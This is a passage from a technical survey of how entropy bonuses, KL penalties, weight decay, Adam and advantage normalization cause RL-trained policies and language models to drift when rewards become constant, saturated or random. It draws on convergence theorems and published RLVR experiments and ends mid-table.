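
The factor $p(1-p)$ makes a confident policy very slow to change. At a gap of 10, A has a probability of 0.99995 and the factor is 0.000045. Since $1/(p(1-p)) = 2 + e^g + e^{-g}$, the time for the gap to fall from 10 to 1 is

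$$T = \frac{1}{2\tau}\int_1^{10} \frac{2 + e^g + e^{-g}}{g}\,dg \approx \frac{1{,}250}{\tau}$$

The policy spends 58% of that time moving from a gap of 10 to a gap of 9. The last stretch, from 5 to 1, takes only $21/\tau$. The entropy would stay below about 0.04 for 98% of the time and then climb to 0.58, which could easily look like a sudden failure late in a run.

The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities, not by how much it changes the logits. For two actions, this means dividing the slope by $p(1-p)$, a quantity called the Fisher information, and the slow factor cancels:

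$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -\tau g$$

The gap now shrinks by the same fraction per unit of time, however confident the policy is. It falls from 10 to 1 in $\ln(10)/\tau$, or $2.3/\tau$, which is about 1/540 of the time it takes with the plain gradient. With $\tau = 0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.1, that is 2,300 steps instead of 1.25 million.

Under the plain gradient, confidence slows learning from reward by the same factor as it slows the drift. If A earns 1 and B earns 0, the logit gap $g$ grows at a rate of $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of A, so going from 1 to 10 takes about 11,000 units of time (ignoring the bonus). Once the rewards are equal, an entropy bonus with $\tau = 0.01$ takes 125,000 units to bring the gap back to 1, about 11 times as long. Under the natural gradient, the gap takes 9 units to open and 230 to close, about 26 times as long. Under both rules, the bonus pushes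 $\tau g$ times as hard as the reward did at the same gap.

### Convergence theorems and their constants

The formal results agree with this picture, though their headline rates can mislead. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that the plain gradient with an entropy bonus converges at a linear rate, meaning that the error falls at least exponentially with the number of steps. Without the bonus, the error falls only in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ counts steps. Their proof shows that each step multiplies a measure of distance from the optimum by at most

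$$1 - \eta\tau \min_a \pi(a)$$

If the reward is constant, this distance is proportional to how far the logits are from all being equal. The guaranteed progress depends on the probability of the least likely action. With two actions, a logit gap of 10 and $\eta\tau = 0.01$, the bound guarantees a reduction of one part in 2.2 million per step. The exact rate is twice that, while the natural gradient reduces the gap by one part in 100 per step.

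Mei and colleagues also prove that the smallest probability never falls below some positive constant, which makes the rate linear. The constant depends on the starting logits, so a policy that was very confident when its reward became constant can converge linearly and still hardly move during a training run. The starting point also strongly affects the plain gradient, without an entropy bonus. In one of their experiments, three actions earned 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to the best action after 100 iterations. Starting from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, it first moved toward the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 iterations to get away from it.

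For the natural gradient, Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, survey results whose rate does not depend on the policy's confidence. For a single decision with a constant reward, the update they give reduces to

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a)^{\,1-\eta\tau}$$

so every log ratio between two probabilities shrinks by the factor $1-\eta\tau$, as in the two-action equation. At $\eta = 1/\tau$, the largest learning rate the theorem allows in this case, one step makes the policy uniform. The same update also maximizes the entropy bonus minus a KL penalty toward the previous policy. The slow decay of the log ratio by a factor of 0.990 per update, worked out earlier for that combination, was therefore a natural-gradient step.

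In *Federated Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Cen and colleagues (2023) report that natural gradient needs about $\frac{1}{\eta\tau}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ steps to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, almost regardless of the number of states and actions. They note that the plain softmax gradient may take exponentially many steps. When the reward is constant, the plain gradient also slows as the number of actions $n$ grows, because near the uniform policy the logits approach equality at a rate of $\tau/n$. With two actions that is half the natural-gradient rate, but with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and one free logit per token it is 150,000 times slower.

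These theorems assume a table with a separate logit for each action in each state. *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends the linear rate for the plain gradient to continuous states and actions. Its policies compute each action's logit as a weighted sum of fixed features, and its regularizer is a KL penalty toward a fixed reference distribution. The rate again depends on the starting weights. The proof requires exact gradients, features that can represent the value of each action, and a penalty that grows without limit as the weights do. The paper gives a simple set of piecewise-linear features for which the last condition fails, because the penalty levels off at $\ln 3$ as the weights grow. The theorem does not cover networks that learn their own features.

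### The rate of return to a reference

A KL penalty obeys the same equations with the gap measured from the reference policy. A natural-gradient step subtracts $\eta\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each logit, which gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a)^{\,1-\eta\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)^{\,\eta\beta}$$

Each step therefore multiplies the log-ratio between the policy and the reference by $1-\eta\beta$, up to a constant that the normalization absorbs.

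Suppose the reference gives A a probability of 0.7 and training has raised it to 0.99. With $\eta\beta = 0.01$, the difference between the policy's logit gap and the reference's halves in 69 steps, or a time of $0.69/\beta$, lowering A's probability to 0.94. The plain gradient includes the factor $p(1-p)$, so it needs a time of about $15/\beta$ to cover the same distance.

Swapping the two policies in the divergence removes most of this slowness. Cen and Chi describe a regularizer called a log barrier, which adds the average of $\ln\pi(a)$ over all actions, with a strength $\omega$. Apart from a constant, this is a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\text{uniform}\,\|\,\pi)$, and Mei and colleagues note that it punishes small probabilities more aggressively than the usual entropy bonus. For two actions, the plain gradient gives

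$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -\omega\,(2p-1)$$

which is almost exactly $-\omega$ when the policy is confident. The gap falls from 10 to 1 in $9.9/\omega$. The sampled KL estimate that Liu and colleagues used, whose average gradient is that of the swapped divergence, behaves in a similar way.

For each update rule, the table gives the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, with a coefficient of 0.001. The last row, for Adam, assumes that the optimizer has already adjusted to the bonus's small gradient.

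| Regularizer and update rule | Gap from 10 to 1 | Gap from 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, plain gradient | 1.25 million | 12.8 billion |
| Log barrier, plain gradient | 9,900 | 19,900 |
| Entropy bonus, natural gradient | 2,300 | 3,000 |
| Entropy bonus, Adam | at most about 4.5 | at most about 140 |

### Adam and the size of the step

Engineers usually train neural networks with neither the plain nor the natural gradient but with Adam or a variant of it. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square:

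$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,\hat g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,\hat g^2, \qquad \text{step} = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

The full algorithm also corrects both averages for starting at zero. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$. The common settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$.

With Adam, a steady gradient gives $m = \hat g$ and $\sqrt v = |\hat g|$, so the weight moves by about $\eta$ per step whether the gradient is large or small. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) lists this invariance to gradient rescaling as an advantage. Once the reward stops varying, the coefficient of the only remaining regularizer therefore no longer sets the speed of the drift. In the two-action example, each logit moves by $\eta$ per step and the gap closes by $2\eta$, whether $\tau$ is 0.01 or 0.001.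 Adam doesn't change where the drift ends, because a gradient of zero is still zero after the division.

Adam does not rescale the regularizer immediately, because $v$ still contains the squares of the old reward gradients. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, derive the size of the update after a constant gradient suddenly changes by a factor $k$. As a share of a full step, after $n$ steps it is

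$$u_n = \frac{\beta_1^n + k\,(1-\beta_1^n)}{\sqrt{\beta_2^n + k^2(1-\beta_2^n)}}$$

if $\epsilon$ is negligible. They were interested in sudden increases, but the formula holds for decreases too. Suppose that the reward gradient vanishes and leaves a regularizer gradient 1,000 times smaller, as in the two-action example with a gap of 10 and $\tau = 0.0001$. The regularizer's update is about a thousandth of a full step at first. It reaches a tenth after about 9,200 steps, 71% after 13,800 and 95% after 16,000.

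The delay depends only weakly on the size of the regularizer. The update reaches 71% of its full size after about $2\ln(1/k)/(1-\beta_2)$ steps, so a gradient ten times smaller adds only 4,600 steps. A run that ends a few thousand steps after the reward stops varying may therefore show almost no drift, even though it would show a lot if continued to 20,000 steps.

Two common interventions shorten the delay. One is to clear the optimizer's internal state, as Liu and colleagues did each time they reset the reference policy. This removes the reward gradients from Adam's running averages, so an entropy bonus gets a full-size step immediately. The other is to bring $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ closer together. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) reports that this can reduce instability in reinforcement learning, where a denominator that lags behind the gradient can cause unexpectedly large updates. If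 both constants were 0.9, the thousandfold smaller gradient would reach 71% of a full step after about 130 steps instead of 13,800.

The lag also matters when a large gradient returns, for example after an engineer repairs a broken grader. By then $v$ is tiny, so the first update is about 3.2 times the intended size. According to Ellis and colleagues' formula, the updates peak at about 6.6 times the intended size after a dozen steps. Their remedy, Adam-Rel, keeps both averages but resets the step counter used in Adam's bias correction, which holds the updates near the intended size. On ten Atari games, an agent trained with Adam-Rel scored 65.7% of the human level, compared with 28.8% for ordinary Adam and 23.5% for clearing Adam's whole state.

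On a solved task, Adam may never scale the regularizer's steps up to full size, because an occasional wrong answer still produces a batch with a large reward gradient, which raises $v$ again. If one batch in 100 has a reward gradient and the regularizer's gradient is 1,000 times smaller, the regularizer's steps stay at about 1% of full size. If the reward then becomes constant because wrong answers pass too, these batches disappear and drift can speed up considerably.

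Slowly reducing the entropy coefficient also does little to slow the drift. If an engineer halves $\tau$ every 10,000 steps, Adam's average of squared gradients follows the shrinking gradient closely enough to keep the steps at about 93% of full size. The drift slows substantially only when the coefficient reaches zero, the learning rate falls, or the gradient becomes comparable to $\epsilon$.

### Where Adam's constant stops the rescaling

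The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and it also sets a floor below which Adam no longer enlarges a gradient. For a steady gradient of size $G$, the step is $G/(G+\epsilon)$ of full size. With $\tau = 0.001$, the bonus's gradient on each logit is $0.001\,g\,p(1-p)$:

| Logit gap | Probability of A | Gradient on each logit | Share of a full step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | $4.5\times10^{-7}$ | 98% |
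| 14.2 | 0.9999993 | $1.0\times10^{-8}$ | 50% |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | $4.1\times10^{-11}$ | 0.4% |

A policy at a gap of 20 therefore barely moves at first, even with Adam, but it accelerates as the gap narrows. The coefficient matters again in this range, because a gradient well below $\epsilon$ produces a step proportional to its size. Engineers could raise $\epsilon$ to protect confident choices from drift, but this would also shrink the steps from small reward gradients.

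In a neural network, the comparison with $\epsilon$ applies to each weight's gradient, which sums contributions from many states. A weight that also affects uncertain choices can have a gradient well above $\epsilon$, and when it moves, the confident choices change too. The two-logit calculation can't show the extent of this effect.

Adam rescales an L2 term in the loss but not the decoupled weight decay of Loshchilov and Hutter. With a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, decoupled decay halves a weight of 0.1 in about 231,000 steps. An L2 term with the same coefficient halves it in fewer than 250 steps if its gradient is the only one left and Adam has adjusted to it. In a run with AdamW and an entropy bonus, the bonus dominates because Adam rescales its gradient but not the decay. A full-size Adam step moves this weight by $3\times10^{-4}$, while the decay moves it by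 $3\times10^{-7}$ per step.

### Directed drift and random walks

A regularizer pushes the policy in a consistent direction, so the policy moves a distance proportional to the number of steps. Noise changes direction from step to step, so the distance grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. An engineer can tell the two apart by repeating a run with different random seeds, since a regularizer moves every copy toward the same endpoint and noise does not.

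After the reward gradient vanishes, Adam's momentum average $m$ still contains the gradient's old direction and keeps moving the weights that way for a few dozen steps. The total movement equals about nine full steps and makes the policy slightly more confident in what it last learned. If the regularizer's gradient points the opposite way and is 1,000 times smaller than the reward gradient was, undoing this movement takes about 3,400 steps, because Adam still scales its updates down based on the earlier, larger gradients.

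Sampling error hides the drift for longer if the algorithm uses no baseline. Suppose the reward is always 1, the probability of A is 0.9, and the algorithm uses the plain gradient. If both rates are treated as fixed, the random change in the gap after $N$ samples is about $2\eta \times 0.3\sqrt N$, while an entropy bonus with $\tau = 0.01$ moves the gap by about $2\eta \times 0.002N$. The change from the bonus becomes larger than the random change after roughly 23,000 samples. Before that, the policy appears to wander with no clear direction.

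Adam doesn't change this comparison, because it divides the regularizer's gradient and the noise by the same number. If the noise is 100 times larger than the regularizer's gradient, the regularizer contributes only about 1% of a full-size step, and its accumulated effect overtakes that of the noise after about 10,000 steps. The regularizer moves the policy at full speed only if the noise disappears along with the reward signal, as it does in GRPO when all the responses in each group get the same reward.

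A learned baseline can also create noise. Many PPO implementations train a second model, the critic, to predict the reward, and compute advantages from its predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how they then normalize the advantages over each batch. The formula is the same one that GRPO applies within a group.

Suppose the reward is constant and the critic's predictions are off by about 0.001, by amounts that vary between states. The advantages then consist only of these errors. Normalization divides them by their standard deviation, about 0.001, which makes them as large as the normalized advantages of an informative reward. Training the critic further shrinks the errors but not the normalized advantages, until the errors are as small as the constant in the formula's denominator.

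Only some of these errors act as pure noise. If the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, the prediction works as an inaccurate baseline. It doesn't change the expected gradient (apart from small effects of the normalization), so the policy takes a random walk with large steps. Many implementations also include differences between the critic's predictions at successive tokens. A token that leads to an overrated position then gets a positive advantage, and the policy learns to produce it until the critic's error is corrected. This false signal pushes the policy in a particular direction, which can change whenever the critic does.

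Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, observed the magnification in language models whose reward was still informative but nearly at its maximum. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. As the training reward approached 1, the normalized advantages grew while the raw advantages stayed small and stable. Removing the normalization gave a comparable training reward and better scores on AIME 2025, a competition-mathematics test outside the training set. The growth returned when they restored the normalization in a run on about 40,000 problems. A critic without bounds predicted rewards outside the possible range of 0 to 1, and training became stable when they limited its output to that range. They didn't test a constant reward, which would take the same mechanism to its extreme because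 the advantages would contain only errors.

*Muesli* (2021), a paper on an algorithm for Atari games, acknowledges that the algorithm's normalized advantages also do not become small even when the policy is close to optimal, so it relies on a falling learning rate to converge. Muesli estimates the scale of the advantages with moving averages. These would delay the magnification after a reward became constant, much as Adam's $v$ does, but would not prevent it.

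GRPO has no critic, so it has nothing to magnify unless rewards differ within a group. *TRiMS* (2026) points out that for right-or-wrong rewards, the squared advantages in any group of $G$ answers with mixed rewards add up to $G$, however few of the answers differ. Suppose a grader passes every answer except one in a thousand, which it fails at random. About 0.8% of groups of eight are then mixed, and each produces an update as strong as one from a group split four to four. If the failures have nothing to do with the answers' content, these updates average to zero and the policy wanders.

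TRiMS avoids overweighting such groups by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group, which works as long as the batch is mixed. In a batch of 1,024 answers with a single failure, the batch's standard deviation is 0.031, and the failed answer gets an advantage of −28, compared with −2.65 under the group formula. So when the reward is nearly constant, TRiMS overweights the failed answer's group more than the group formula does.

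A learned grader adds noise to almost every score. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as the answer's true quality plus noise and shows that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the noise when true qualities are close together. If all answers are equally good, the scores differ only by noise, and the division scales even tiny differences up to full-size advantages. Removing the division improved results with dense, noisy scores and made little difference on mathematics problems with exact grading.

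Removing advantage normalization doesn't guarantee that the updates shrink, because Adam also normalizes the gradient. Qi and colleagues argue that raw advantages let the updates diminish naturally as a policy approaches the optimum. Their small-dataset runs lasted 1,500 iterations of four steps each, or 6,000 steps. If a gradient suddenly became 1,000 times smaller, Adam with its common settings would still be taking steps only 2% of full size 6,000 steps later, so the updates would have stayed small in those runs. In a run three times as long, the same gradient would produce nearly full-size steps, and if it came only from critic errors, the policy would take a random walk at the full learning rate.

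## Language models trained with a saturated reward or none

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experimental match to a constant reward in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained language models on a single mathematics problem to find out how little data RLVR needs. The model soon solved the problem almost every time, so there was very little reward signal for most of the run. To find out what produced the gains, they also removed terms from the training formula, including the reward itself.

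### One problem, repeated

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an open mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it on 1,209 problems and ranked these by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during training. The top-ranked problem asks for the speed of the wind, given the pressure on a sail. Its labeled answer is 12.8, although 12.7 is more exact. Before training, the model got most of the steps right. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of cases and 12.8 in 6.3%.

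Each training step used 128 copies of this problem and eight answers per copy, and the optimizer made eight updates from these 1,024 answers. The reward was 1 if an answer's final result matched the label and 0 otherwise. By default, the loss contained an entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward the starting model, each with a coefficient of 0.001. Weight decay was 0.01 and the learning rate was $10^{-6}$.

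On MATH500, a standard test of 500 competition problems, the model's score rose from 36.0 to 74.0. Training on all 1,209 problems instead raised it to 75.2. The table shows the scores after training on only the sail problem with different terms in the loss.

| Terms in the loss | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8 |
| Weight decay and KL penalty | 39.0 |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4 |
| Entropy bonus, weight decay and KL penalty | 65.4 |
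| Reward | 71.8 |
| Reward, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8 |
| Reward and entropy bonus | 75.6 |
| All four | 74.8 |

Each score is the best that any saved checkpoint reached on MATH500, so it doesn't show how the model changed afterwards. With no terms in the loss, the weights never change, but the score is 39.8 rather than the released model's 36.0. The training software stores weights at a higher numerical precision than the released model uses, and the stored copy of the starting model scored 39.6. Relative to that copy, the entropy bonus alone added about 24 points, not the 27 that the paper reports.

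### Regularizers without a reward

Neither weight decay nor the KL penalty changed the score, but this doesn't show how strongly either would move a trained policy. Training starts at the reference policy, where the KL penalty's gradient is zero, as it is right after an engineer resets the reference. Weight decay could act from the first step, but at these settings it shrinks the weights by only 0.016% in 2,000 steps.

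With only the entropy bonus in the loss, the model's score rose to 63.4 within 20 steps. Test accuracy then quickly fell to zero because the model's outputs became random. Two other models also improved for a few steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 40.8 to 47.8 after 10 steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0 to 57.2 after 4. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the six tests, all three models got worse.

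Wang and colleagues suspect that the early gain comes from fixing the format of the model's answers. The grading program looks for the final result inside a box, and only about 60% of the starting model's MATH500 answers contained one. Up to about 40% of its answers ended in repeated text, which can prevent the model from giving a final result. When the researchers rewarded any answer from which the program could extract a result, right or wrong, training on the sail problem reached 65.4, close to the score with the entropy bonus alone. A bonus that favors less likely tokens could plausibly break a loop of repeated text, but the researchers left a rigorous analysis to future work. If they are right, the bonus made the model's existing ability easier to grade without teaching it mathematics.

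The derivation for an entropy bonus predicts the later collapse. The loss covered only the sail problem, but accuracy fell across all of MATH500, so the change on that one prompt must have reached the others through the shared weights. With the same bonus and the reward switched on, the model reached 75.6, the highest score in the table. The two runs differ only in the reward term, so the reward kept the bonus from destroying the policy.

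A KL penalty with the same coefficient would probably not have prevented the collapse. Suppose that the reference is certain of one token in a vocabulary of 150,000, and that the bonus and the penalty act on each token separately. Wang and colleagues use the same sampled KL estimate as Liu and colleagues, so the penalty pulls with the gradient of the swapped divergence. The bonus and the penalty then balance when the probability $p$ of that token satisfies

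$$p\,\big(1 + 150{,}000\,e^{-1/p}\big) = 1$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.10. At nine positions out of ten, the policy would produce a token that the reference never uses.

One run had all the regularizers on and a reward that was practically constant. The researchers replaced the label 12.8 with an arbitrary number that the model could neither guess nor learn to give, so almost every answer got a reward of 0. The best test score was 64.4, about the same as with the entropy bonus alone. They also tried the label 4, a wrong answer that the model can learn to give. Training accuracy on this label saturated, and the best test score was 57.0, lower than with almost no reward.

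The choice of prompt also matters. The model almost never earned a reward on two problems in the original set, one because its label was wrong and the other because it was too hard. Training on them gave best scores of 54.0 and 45.0, well below the 64.4 from the sail problem with an impossible label.

In another experiment, 90% of the 1,209 problems had random wrong labels, which left about 120 correct ones. The model still reached 67.8, compared with 73.6 when all the labels were correct. The reward did almost nothing to counter the regularizers on most of these prompts, but the roughly 120 correctly labeled ones were apparently enough to keep the model working, at least until its best checkpoint.

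### After the model has solved its problem

With the correct setup, accuracy on the sail problem leveled off before step 100, but test scores kept rising. The average over six mathematics tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a geometry problem as the only training example, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. They did not see it with the 1,209 problems, where training accuracy was still rising after 2,000 steps but test scores had stopped improving by about step 1,000.

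At step 500 the model gave an ordinary solution to the sail problem. From about step 1,300 its answers became longer and more varied, and the entropy rose. At step 1,860 it surrounded a correct calculation with unrelated words in several languages and fragments of code. It scored 74.0 on MATH500 at this step. The test answer printed in the paper is readable and tries a method the model had not used on that test problem at step 1,300.

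This fits the optimum for an entropy bonus on a solved task. The grader checks only the final result, so a clean solution and a page of nonsense containing the right number both earn 1. The bonus favors spreading probability over all answers that earn the same reward, and far more of these are nonsense than clean solutions. The KL penalty was applied throughout, but its coefficient of 0.001 did not keep the text readable.

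The entropy bonus also accounts for part of the late gain on the tests. Test scores improved little after step 150 without the bonus, but the average rose by a further 2.3 points with it. Sampling the training answers at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6 added another 0.8. Raising the bonus coefficient from 0.001 to 0.003 lowered the best MATH500 score from 74.8 to 73.6.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that the entropy bonus makes the model try different ways of writing its answers, while the reward term discourages any new pattern that leads to a wrong result on the sail problem. Only patterns that preserve correctness would then survive. This would explain why the gibberish did not lower test scores, whereas training with the entropy bonus alone quickly ruined them. They did not test the conjecture by removing the reward after the model had solved the problem.

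The guard works only if the reward still varies sometimes. The entropy bonus causes occasional errors, and the researchers found that the gradient from the reward stayed above zero after step 100. Few errors are needed. With 128 groups of eight answers, a success rate of 99.9% gives about one group per training step that contains both right and wrong answers, and 99% gives about ten.

Not every model scored well on the test late in training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on a larger reasoning model's answers, got worse after about 100 steps of training on one example, but kept improving for longer with 4 or 16 examples. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began to decline before step 200 in almost every setup, including training on the full set of problems. The study does not isolate the cause of these declines, so they may have little to do with the entropy bonus.

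### A bonus too strong for a working reward

An entropy bonus can ruin a language model even while right and wrong answers still earn different rewards. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy coefficient of 0.005, and its entropy had exploded by step 40. A coefficient of 0.001 caused no explosion. At a safe strength, the bonus barely raised average accuracy over five tests, from 44.2 to 44.5.

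They compared the original model with the model from step 40 on a competition problem. Before training, a few sensible tokens held almost all of the probability for the first word of the answer. By step 40, the entropy bonus had spread that probability out. The original model was uncertain at only a few positions in its answer, often at words such as "then" that determine where the argument goes next. The step-40 model was uncertain at almost every position, and its text was mostly meaningless.

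Jiang and colleagues blame the size of the vocabulary and the length of the answers. A simulated robot chooses a few numbers at each of several hundred steps, whereas a language model chooses among more than a hundred thousand tokens at each of several thousand steps. If a policy gives one token a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative 0.01, its entropy is 0.056. If it spreads the same 0.01 over 150,000 tokens, its entropy is 0.175, about three times as high, so the entropy bonus rewards a policy for leaking probability to tokens that make no sense in the context.

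A small probability of unsuitable tokens matters more in longer answers. If 1% of the probability at each position goes to such tokens, only about one in 23,000 answers of 1,000 tokens will contain none. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an unsuitable token may also make the model less certain about the next one, setting off a chain reaction. They also write that the accumulated bonus grows with the length of the answer, but this is doubtful because their formula averages the entropy over the tokens.

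If the text breaks down so far that every answer is meaningless, every answer scores 0, and the reward no longer opposes an entropy bonus that was only slightly too strong while the reward still worked. SIREN's entropy anchor is meant to prevent this.

### Random rewards

If a coin flip decides whether each answer earns 1 or 0, all 16 rewards in a group agree only about once in 33,000 groups. GRPO therefore keeps updating the policy, even though the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct.

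*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reported the 21.4-point gain of Qwen2.5-Math-7B described earlier and attributed it to clipping. GRPO reuses each batch of answers for several updates and tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Once this ratio passes a limit, usually 1.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes the token's probability up. Because the limit is on a ratio, a common token can gain much more probability than a rare one before reaching it. On this account, clipping strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

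One such habit is reasoning by writing code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that used code this way rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and code use correlated with accuracy.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested the clipping explanation by switching clipping off. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, groups of 16 answers and no KL penalty. The policy's entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Test accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation assumes a tabular policy with plain exponential updates, so it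 is only a rough guide to a network trained with Adam.

Their analysis also shows that noise can change entropy systematically. To first order, random rewards should leave entropy unchanged on average. The second-order change is proportional to $-\Phi$, and for a policy that gives one of two actions a probability of $p$,

$$\Phi = 1 + (1 - 2p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Entropy falls on average if $p$ lies between 0.176 and 0.824 and rises otherwise. At $p = 0.9$, $\Phi$ is −0.76, so unclipped noise makes the policy less certain. At $p = 0.6$, $\Phi$ is 0.92, so the noise makes the policy more certain. Clipping adds a downward push in both cases. Random rewards can therefore raise or lower a policy's entropy even without an entropy bonus.

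Chen and colleagues don't list an entropy coefficient for these runs. Wang and colleagues, who used the same training software, note that it added an entropy bonus by default. If the bonus was on, it may have caused some of the rise in entropy in the unclipped runs. The difference between clipped and unclipped runs would still come from clipping, since both would have had the same bonus.

Entropy did not predict accuracy in these experiments. A model distilled into Llama 8B improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 unclipped steps. Its gradients then exploded around step 150, and performance dropped sharply. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on harder AIME problems, did not improve meaningfully after 20 passes through the data, and its test curve looked like a random walk.

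### The dispute over the gains

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help strong models because such rewards damage them less. They define damage as the advantage that correct answers should have received but did not. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, the expected damage is $n(G-n)/G$. In a group of 16, this is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The formula also gives the total advantage that correct answers would receive from a working grader, so random rewards remove all of it on average, however skilled the model is. A strong model has less advantage to lose, which can explain why its test scores fluctuate less but not why they go up.

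Another explanation is that the models had seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), as summarized in *Checking the Checkers*, found that when given 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper also tested training with random rewards, inverted rewards, and rewards for matching a common wrong answer. On a test without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

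The distilled Llama model is Chen and colleagues' main evidence against the contamination explanation, since it also gained from random rewards. However, they report that both the model it came from and its teacher show contamination on MATH500, and that a smaller Qwen model, which may also be contaminated, gained less. Their results suggest that contamination isn't enough to produce a gain, but they don't show that a model can gain without it.

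*Probe with Participation Trophies* provides better evidence, using newly generated arithmetic problems. It trained OLMo-2 7B from checkpoints saved during pretraining. From one checkpoint with 13.5% accuracy, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four of the runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, account for nearly all of this gain. Across twelve checkpoints from the same stage of pretraining, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

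Such differences between runs point to noise rather than a regularizer. Noise can still raise the average, because a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5.

The starting weights and the prompt determine how often training on random rewards helps. Another experiment trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 pairs of runs. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points of accuracy on average and reached 80.0% in its best run. The earlier one gained 0.6 points and never ended above 9.5%. A further experiment replaced the training problems with random tokens. A model that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The paper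 acknowledges that the model may only have learned a better way of producing answers it could already find.

According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. The results are hard to compare because Oertell's group limited answers to 1,024 tokens, used one-fifth the learning rate and trained on other problems. The prompts also differ, since Chen and colleagues told the model to put its answer in a box and Shao and colleagues did not. If much of the early gain comes from fixing the answer format, this difference alone could change the size of the effect.

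### The missing constant-reward run

The main comparison in *Spurious Rewards* includes correct labels, majority-vote labels, wrong labels, a reward for formatting and random rewards, but no reward that is the same for every answer. The KL coefficient in that setup was zero, so a constant reward would have changed the model only through weight decay and any entropy bonus. It could have shown the effects of the regularizers only if the researchers had turned them on.

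None of these experiments taught a model a behavior, then made its reward constant and continued training with the regularizers on. The run on the sail problem kept some reward signal to the end. The run with the impossible label had no reward signal from the start, so it can't show how quickly a regularizer undoes what reinforcement learning has taught. The sail experiment would measure this if the grader accepted every answer after step 100 and the rest of the loss stayed the same.

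The fast collapse under the entropy bonus alone is a poor guide to how long such a run would take, because the optimizer in that experiment had no old reward gradients to delay the bonus's effect. If the bonus's gradient were 1,000 times smaller than the reward's had been, Adam with its common settings would need about 8,800 updates to move the weights as far as the entropy-only run did in its first 160. At eight updates per step, that is about 1,100 training steps instead of 20.

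## When drift makes the reward vary again

On a solved task, drift eventually produces mistakes, which earn less than correct answers. The rewards in a batch then differ again, and the reward gradient pushes the policy back toward the correct action. This push grows as mistakes become more common, so the policy settles where the push and the regularizer cancel. Of the four ways a reward can stop varying, this correction happens only where the policy can still drift into an action that earns less.

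### The balance with an entropy bonus

Suppose one action is right and earns 1, while $n$ other actions are wrong and earn 0. With an entropy bonus of coefficient $\tau$, the best policy takes the right action with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{1/\tau}}{e^{1/\tau} + n}$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, the right action is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as any single wrong one. The policy picks the right action 99.995% of the time when there is one wrong action, but only about 18% of the time when there are 100,000, because the wrong actions together are then more likely than the right one.

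| Wrong actions | Right at $\tau = 0.1$ | Right at $\tau = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | over 99.9999% |
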